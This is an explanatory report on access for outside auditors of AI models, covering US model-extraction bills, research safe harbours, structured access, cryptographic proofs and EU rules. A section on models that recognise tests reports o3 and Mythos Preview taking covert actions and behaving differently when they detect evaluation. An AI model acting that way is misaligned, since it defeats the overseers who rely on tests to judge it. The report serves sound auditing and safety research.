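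A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on October 22. It would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. Even voluntary standards could affect auditors if companies based their filters on them.

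None of this had changed the rules for querying by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass H.R. 8283.

### What counts as a model extraction attack

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines an attack by four elements, and the Senate bill repeats the definition almost word for word.

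1. The target is a closed-source AI model with a US owner. The owner keeps the parameters or similar key information secret, sets terms for using the model, and offers access through an interface it controls.
2. Someone extracts the model's capabilities without authorisation.
3. The purpose is "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model".
4. The extraction gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits; or it uses fraudulent or misrepresented credentials; or it breaks terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to build or improve another model. Any one of these is enough.

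Under the bill, the government may infer the purpose from the circumstances, including the volume and pattern of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and timing that fits the development of another model. Training that complies with the owner's terms, or that the owner has expressly authorised, is not an attack.

The definition sets no minimum for the size of the target or the number of queries. It covers "any artificial intelligence model" that meets the conditions, and the bill doesn't define artificial intelligence. A US lender's credit model behind an online form could therefore qualify, and copying it could take three queries.

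The penalties are narrower than the definition, since they apply only to foreign "entities of concern". These include anyone based in or controlled from China or Russia, as well as any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. A laboratory in Toronto would therefore become an entity of concern by doing what the definition describes. The Senate bill treats everyone located in the United States as a US person, which would protect a foreign student on an American campus. The House bill does not define "United States person".

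### A rival, a university and a journalist

Suppose a rival company opens thousands of accounts under false names and trains its own model on the answers. This meets every element of the definition, and the fourth in all three ways. Under the bill, a Chinese company could face a public listing and sanctions for this, but an American company would face no penalty, and the model's owner would have to rely on contract law and the older statutes.

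Suppose a university queries a closed model through one account in its own name and trains a surrogate to measure bias. Its ultimate aim is a measurement, but it still extracts the target's behaviour to train another model, so it probably meets the third element. Whether it meets the fourth depends on the company's terms. If they prohibit only training competing models, the university has a good argument that a small surrogate doesn't breach them. If they prohibit training any model on the outputs, the same work is an attack unless the company agrees to it. Measuring the bias by direct estimation would fall outside the definition because it involves training no model.

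A journalist who opens several accounts under different names and ages to see whether a service treats customers differently is clearly using misrepresented credentials. But the journalist isn't building or improving a model, so the third element is missing and there is no attack. The provision on inferring purpose could still count against the journalist, because long runs of similar questions and coordinated accounts are two of the four listed signs. The timing of another model's development should help the journalist, who has no such model.

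| | Rival with fake accounts | University with a surrogate | Journalist with several accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose is another model | Yes | Probably | No |
| Breaks a listed rule | All three | Depends on the terms | False credentials |
| Model extraction attack | Yes | Depends on the terms | No |
| Penalties possible | If foreign | If foreign and an attack | No |

These readings are based on the bill's text as introduced in the House, which no court or agency has interpreted. The bill poses little direct risk to an American university or newspaper. It poses more to foreign universities and newspapers, and it might also pose more to an American university that works with a laboratory on the sanctions list.

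### The argument over research

Supporters can point to the bill's opening section, which calls authorised training practices a legitimate research method, "fundamentally distinct" from extraction attacks. They also describe a narrow target. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs H.R. 8283, says the bill would close a loophole that lets China get round controls on AI chips by distilling American models. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty describes attackers who typically circumvent technical controls, use fraudulent credentials and break the terms of use. Someone who did all three would hardly resemble a researcher, but the bill requires only one of them.

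Protection for authorised work also depends on the company, which writes the terms and grants the exceptions. This is reasonable when a developer licenses its model for training, but it works badly for audits, because the company may refuse permission for reasons unrelated to theft.

Maldonado supports the House bill but wants Congress to narrow it. She argues that private contracts often prohibit conduct that poses little or no security risk, and that federal sanctions should not depend on breaking one. She would require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. The rival would still meet this test, but a university using its own name would not, even if it broke the terms. However, a foreign company could also openly breach the terms by distilling a model through accounts in its own name, and this would not count as an attack. The main exception is a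 company in a country the provider doesn't serve, since it usually has to disguise its location first.

Her version would still apply to some auditors. An auditor arguably meets both of her conditions by training a surrogate and opening accounts under other names to check that registered accounts aren't getting better answers. Her separate request for explicit safe harbours for academic research, legitimate security testing and open-source development is therefore important.

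She also objects to how the government would name attackers. The public list would probably depend on what AI companies disclose, and the bill bars the government from publishing the companies' confidential information without permission. A laboratory that a company had wrongly accused might therefore never see the evidence. She wants a public summary of the evidence for each listing, which the accused laboratory could respond to, although outsiders still couldn't check the company's logs.

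### Safe harbours for good-faith research

The proposal for a safe harbour in AI research goes back to Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, who argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of lawsuits and account bans was discouraging independent testing. They asked companies to provide a legal safe harbour by promising not to sue over good-faith research that followed their rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, which would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension, and universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualified for it. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

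The technical half addresses loss of access, the obstacle that the Copyright Office identified later that year. A promise not to sue does little to help an auditor who loses access halfway through 7,012 queries.

Companies have mostly responded with programmes for finding particular kinds of flaw. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected testers to look for ways round its safeguards, with rewards of up to $15,000. Such a programme protects people who look for the failures the company wants found, but not someone who measures bias without an invitation. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many companies, published a broader standard agreement. Companies that adopt it treat good-faith AI research as authorised, do not take legal action against it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service.

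Such promises would matter more if either bill became law. Both bills exclude training that falls within "a permitted exception" or that the owner expressly authorises, so if a company's safe harbour covered surrogate models, the Toronto laboratory's training would fall outside the definition. The company could still limit the safe harbour to research it likes, or withdraw it. If the laboratory had to ask permission first, the company would also learn that an audit was coming.

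## Access arrangements for auditors

A safe harbour lets an auditor keep sending queries, but it doesn't make the answers more informative. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven leading developers gave outside researchers comprehensive protection even for sending queries. An auditor who wants more information has to agree a separate arrangement with the model's owner. Charnock and colleagues use "structured access" to mean controlled interfaces that give evaluators access to more of a model while limiting misuse. The table compares seven arrangements.

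| Arrangement | What an auditor can measure | What could leak | Whose honesty it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary customers get | A small model's parameters; a large model's skills, over many queries | The company's, in treating auditors like customers | Queries, delays and bans |
| Registered research account | The same, with larger samples | The same, faster | The company's, in serving the same model | Vetting, and the loss of surprise |
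| Grey-box interface | Small effects, reasoning, abilities behind safeguards | Architecture, reasoning, dangerous answers | Both sides' | Special model versions and staff time |
| Work on the developer's premises | Internal mechanisms and confidential documents | What auditors remember or carry out | The auditors', and the company's in supplying the right model | Travel, screening and supervision |
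| Secure environment that runs the auditor's code | Any test the auditor can program | Whatever the results reveal | The makers of the environment, and whoever releases the results | Engineering and slow debugging |
| Cryptographic proof | A property chosen in advance | Little beyond the result | The proof software's makers, and whoever picks the test data | Computing power |
| Full release of the weights | Anything the model can do, even after retraining | The whole model, permanently | The auditor's, and that of everyone with access to the auditor's computers | Secure storage and powerful hardware |

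### Ordinary and registered accounts

An auditor who uses the public interface tests the same system that customers use, with its filters and hidden instructions in place. The provider also can't easily single out an auditor with an ordinary account for special treatment. This access suits a fairness audit, but not a test of what a model could do if misused. Charnock and colleagues point out that filters can hide a model's real abilities, that rate limits can leave too few answers for a reliable result, and that testing starts only after release, when the harm may already have happened.

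A provider can lift its limits for registered users. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity of cybersecurity researchers and gives them more permissive models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) points out that the programme doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation. An auditor measuring bias in hiring would have to use the same interface as everyone else.

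### Why queries may not be enough

In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and made the best-known case against it. One of their arguments is that an auditor who can only send queries can't study a system's parts separately.

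Suppose two AI systems each give a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests. In the first, the model answers every request, but a separate filter blocks 99% of the answers. In the second, the model refuses 90% of the requests, and a filter blocks 90% of the remaining answers. An auditor who can only query the systems would see the same 1% rate in both. But if an attacker bypassed the filters, the first system would answer every dangerous request, while the second would answer only 10% of them. Grey-box access is enough to reveal this difference, since it can let the auditor test the models with the filters switched off.

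Answering other questions requires deeper access. Safety training can leave harmful abilities dormant, and an auditor who can fine-tune the model can test whether further training on a few examples brings them back. An auditor who can read activations can look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. A finite number of queries could reveal this problem but couldn't rule it out. However, if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adjust its answers to that claim.

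Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect, and the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues show that an auditor with full access to the weights can still miss something. The argument also matters much less for simple models. The outsider recovered all the parameters of the lender's credit model with three queries, which turned black-box access into white-box access.

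### Models that recognise tests

By 2026, evaluators of language models had another reason to ask for more access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave better than in ordinary use. This can distort an audit even if the company does nothing dishonest.

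Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to measure how references to being tested affected its behavior. When they removed passages suggesting that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the rate without those passages by nearly half. Customers can't edit a model's reasoning through a standard interface, so the experiment needed OpenAI's cooperation.

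Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal every case in which it recognises a test. Anthropic tested its model Mythos Preview with probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a concept in a model's activations, and with a tool that translates activations into text. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in 6.5% of cases using these methods, but this appeared in the model's own text in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to test recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same tools that a company's own staff use, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need them.

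Apollo Research goes further and says evaluators must assume that test recognition is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The figures don't support that as a general rule. If the probes found every case in Mythos Preview, recognition could have changed a measured average by at most 6.5 percentage points, because the model behaved normally in the other 93.5% of cases. But those few cases may be the ones that matter when the behaviour is rare and dangerous. Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome, since it evaluates models for the leading developers, and three of Casper's co-authors worked there.

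### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Their three access levels combine access to the model, information about it and time.

| | Level 1 | Level 2, in addition | Level 3, in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, visible reasoning, versions without refusals or filters | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning, filter responses | Activations, gradients, full access to filters |
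| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | Detailed evaluation methods, tool settings | Full internal reports, breakdown of training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

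The levels rise together because each kind of access makes the others more useful. An evaluator with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a lack of time because they give a precise result from fewer answers.

Evaluators have often had less than even Level 1 access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR, another evaluator, could get only an assurance from OpenAI that its findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues think that leading developers could already offer Level 2, because contracts and controlled interfaces can contain most of the risk. However, they relied on public information, so companies may have given some evaluators more access than is publicly known.

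### What can leak, and how to stop it

Hurel and colleagues looked at the same question from the owner's side in a study for RUSI, a London defence think tank, with funding from Google. They drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators, and rated how much each type of access adds to seven security risks. The table shows three of these types.

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals |
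|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning how to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting round its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after the audit | Medium | Not rated | High |

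The ratings are expert judgements, which the study calls indicative, and they don't account for the number of queries. Sending queries gets a medium rating for theft whether an auditor sends 7,012 or a competitor sends 151 million, although the number determines whether the answers are useful for broadly copying a large model.

Giving auditors a model's weights risks a leak that can't be reversed. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The risk grows with each recipient. If each of 20 auditors independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

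For less drastic arrangements, Hurel and colleagues recommend login details that expire automatically, security screening, session logs, and contracts that require auditors to destroy data afterwards. Most of these measures barely hinder an honest auditor, but some of the other controls they recommend could weaken the audit. If the company reviews the pattern of queries, it learns what the auditor suspects. If it restricts the interface to a predefined task, the auditor can't follow up a surprising answer. A ban on "distillation-style" data logging could stop auditors from keeping the transcripts that others need to check their findings, unless the contract defines the term narrowly.

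### On the premises, or by sending code

Auditors can inspect a model at the developer's offices without the weights leaving the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Auditors may remember trade secrets, but Casper and colleagues suggest that employees could be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from their competitors. The bigger practical problems are that supervising the visitors costs money and that the auditors work on machines the company controls, so they need a way to check that the model they are given is the one customers use.

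In a secure environment, the auditor sends code to the company instead of receiving the model. In one design that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor gets full access to a mock version of the model and data and uses it to write the tests. The company then runs the finished code on the real model and returns the results. Special hardware called a secure enclave can keep the company from reading the auditor's tests and the auditor from reading the weights, but both must then trust the hardware's maker.

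The results can still reveal the model's weights. One layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. If the layer takes in 4,096 numbers, an auditor who receives its inputs and outputs for 4,096 independent cases can compute the entire matrix by solving linear equations. One long document could supply that many cases. Casper and colleagues warn that such products of weights and activations may allow the weights to be reconstructed even though none are shared.

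Limiting the size of the results helps protect a large model's weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the environment releases 10 megabytes, the results have room for only a 200,000th of the file, whatever code the auditor runs. The inputs and outputs of the layer above wouldn't fit either, since they would take 67 megabytes in 16-bit numbers. But 2,000 worked solutions of 300 tokens take only about 2.4 megabytes, and that many were enough to copy a small model's skill at school mathematics. For a large model, the company therefore has to check what the results contain as well as their size. A size limit can't protect the lender's credit model, because its three parameters fit into 12 bytes.

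Few people have tried secure environments on a commercial language model, so nearly all the evidence for them comes from designs, small trials and other industries. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using a small public model as a stand-in. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators hadn't yet piloted white-box access to closed models. They add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that the tools need to be more efficient for large computations.

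### Proving fairness without showing the model

Cryptography lets an auditor check a calculation without seeing the secret numbers in it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the two tools using the example of an insurer that wants to keep its model private. A commitment ties the insurer to one model without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that a statement about that model is true, and reveals nothing else. An audit of the lender's model could work as follows.

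1. The lender combines its three parameters with a long random number, computes a short code from the result and publishes the code. It can't feasibly find other parameters that give the same code.
2. The auditor chooses the test applicants, for example the ten people from the bias-probe example, five in each group.
3. The lender runs its model on them in private. It approves three people in group A and two in group B, a parity gap of 0.2.
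4. The lender proves one statement, that it knows parameters which match the published code and give these ten people a gap of at most 0.25. The auditor checks the proof but doesn't learn the parameters or any individual decision.

The random number in the first step matters because the model is small. If each parameter lay between −5 and 5 and had two decimals, there would be only about a billion combinations. Without the random number, anyone could compute the code for each combination and find the one that matched.

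To make the proof, the lender's software writes every step of the calculation in whole numbers. For an applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.3, it can multiply everything by 10 and check that 3 × 6 − 4 × 3 + 10 = 16, which is positive and so means approval. It then combines the steps into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the calculation is false, checking a point that the auditor picks at random from a very large set will almost certainly expose the error. Random masks keep the values at that point from revealing the parameters.

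The commitment also helps detect changes to the model after the audit. The lender can attach to each later decision a proof that it came from the committed model. Customers don't have to check every proof. If more than 1% of decisions came from another model, an auditor who asked for proofs of 300 random decisions would detect this with 95% probability, provided the lender had to make the decisions before it knew which ones the auditor would pick.

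*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a system in which a bank proves that it computed credit-risk scores correctly on approved data. The auditor receives only a proof, a verification key and short codes for the model and data. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) tests whether a committed model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on reference data, and alerts the auditor if the error exceeds a public threshold. ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reviews, also has the company commit to its training data and prove that it trained the model on that data. Auditors can then request other tests of the model or the data.

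### What a proof leaves open

A proof establishes that the lender did the arithmetic correctly, but ten applicants are too few to represent a whole population. The auditor still needs a random sample of about 7,012 people to measure the parity gap to within 0.05, and those people have to resemble the real applicants. Luck and colleagues show that a company that knows the test data in advance can pass an audit with a model that behaves quite differently on fresh data from the same population. The auditor should therefore draw a new sample only after the company has committed to its model.

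An auditor can also infer information about the model from a proof's result. If the auditor could choose groups of one person each, the gap would reveal individual decisions, and enough of those would reveal the model. The company therefore needs to restrict the groups, just as it has to control the pairs in Ajarra and Basu's bias probes. The auditor also has to know in advance what to ask, so a proof won't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test.

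### Proofs for large models

These calculations are trivial for three parameters, but a language model does billions for every token. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The paper's lighter method takes milliseconds because it checks only a random path through the network. But each proof discloses some of the weights, so the method is a poor choice for a closed model.

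By November 2026 full proofs had become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved every step of a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for 7,012 answers would cost about $450 and take seven and a half days. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and three such audits would produce more than that. Sable is therefore suitable for checking whether a service runs the published version of an open model.

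Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It handles a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 400 billion parameters, of which the model uses about 16 billion for each token. On one processor, it proves texts of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens a second, so 7,012 such texts would take 18 hours. By default, each proof covers only the next token, which is enough if the model answers "yes" or "no" immediately but not if it reasons first. FlashProve also checks only the most likely token, whereas commercial services often pick tokens at random.

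Both systems prove statements about a copy of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds differently from one machine to another. Sable's copy chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a test on Wikipedia text, and FlashProve's did so at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. These differences may rarely change a clear "yes" to a "no", and Sable's copy scored only 1.4 points lower on a general knowledge test. But if a company audits the copy and serves the original, its proof applies to a slightly different model from the one it serves. Serving the copy would solve this, with some loss of quality.

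In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes avoiding the copy by checking random pieces of the original calculation, allowing for normal rounding. But at the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. This check may expose a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it is far too lenient for a fairness audit, where changing one word can reverse a decision. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens to 10% makes the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song demonstrated the main system on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

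Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer, and Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient commercial setup needs just to read the same text. A company could do this for an audit or random checks, but doing it for every conversation is still impractical.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act lets public authorities demand access to AI systems. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if documents alone are insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A company that refuses can be fined. For high-risk systems such as credit scoring, Article 74 gives national authorities access to documentation and data, and to source code if other tests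 have proved insufficient. Neither article gives universities or newspapers a right to test a model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to that. Companies that sign it agree in Appendix 3.5 to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models with systemic risk. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. The Code calls for adequate access and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days, but it leaves companies considerable discretion over what access is appropriate.

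Charnock and colleagues match the proposed Level 1 to what the Code calls best practice, Level 2 to the state of the art and Level 3 to more innovative methods. Four months later, Apollo Research wanted official guidelines to count access to activations as state of the art, which would move part of Level 3 into Level 2. Its strongest argument is that at least one developer already uses such methods internally. However, outside evaluators had little experience with these methods, and requiring access that few can use well would add risk without much benefit.

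American state laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to give evaluators access. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. A developer could comply with both laws while giving auditors only the access the public has.

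### A bank's credit model

Technical barriers do little to protect the bank's model. Three queries are enough to copy it, and even a detailed report of approval rates by income and debt would roughly show where it separates approvals from rejections. A leak would hurt the bank commercially and help some applicants game the system, but it wouldn't spread a dangerous capability, so contracts and professional secrecy are reasonable safeguards.

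The most suitable arrangement is therefore to show the supervisor everything, on the bank's premises or in a secure environment. The supervisor needs no special hardware to read the model's three parameters. The applicants' records are more valuable to the auditor than the model, because both the parity gap and the rate of wrongful refusals depend on them. The records are also more sensitive, so the auditor's code should run where they are kept.

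An outside auditor whom the bank doesn't trust with the parameters could use a zero-knowledge proof instead. The proof takes very little computation for such a small model, and the commitment keeps the bank from switching to a less fair model after the audit. The auditor still needs an independent way to check that the records are complete, since the bank could leave out the people it treated worst.

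### A frontier language model

A few thousand answers reveal very little of a frontier model, while a leak of the weights would reveal all of it and couldn't be undone. The company can therefore allow auditors many queries but has to tightly restrict access to the weights. To measure bias, an auditor could use a registered account that provides log-probabilities and answers the company hasn't silently altered, plus some ordinary accounts for comparison.

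Tests of dangerous capabilities need more access than a bias study. The evaluator should be able to see the model's reasoning, switch off its filters, query a version that doesn't refuse and fine-tune the model, all on the developer's servers. A leaked transcript could then contain dangerous instructions, so the case for screening and short-lived logins is also much stronger. If it may recognise the tests, the evaluator also needs access to the model's activations, either on the developer's premises or in an environment that checks outgoing data. Handing over the weights would be more convenient, but would allow few tests that the developer's machines couldn't run.

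Proofs have a smaller role here, because nobody can list in advance all the ways such a model might cause harm. They could help with a simpler problem that Charnock and colleagues raise. A model can change considerably in the weeks before release, so the version evaluators test may not be the one customers get. If the developer committed to the model when testing began, evaluators could later ask for proofs of a few hundred random answers to check whether the released model was the same one.
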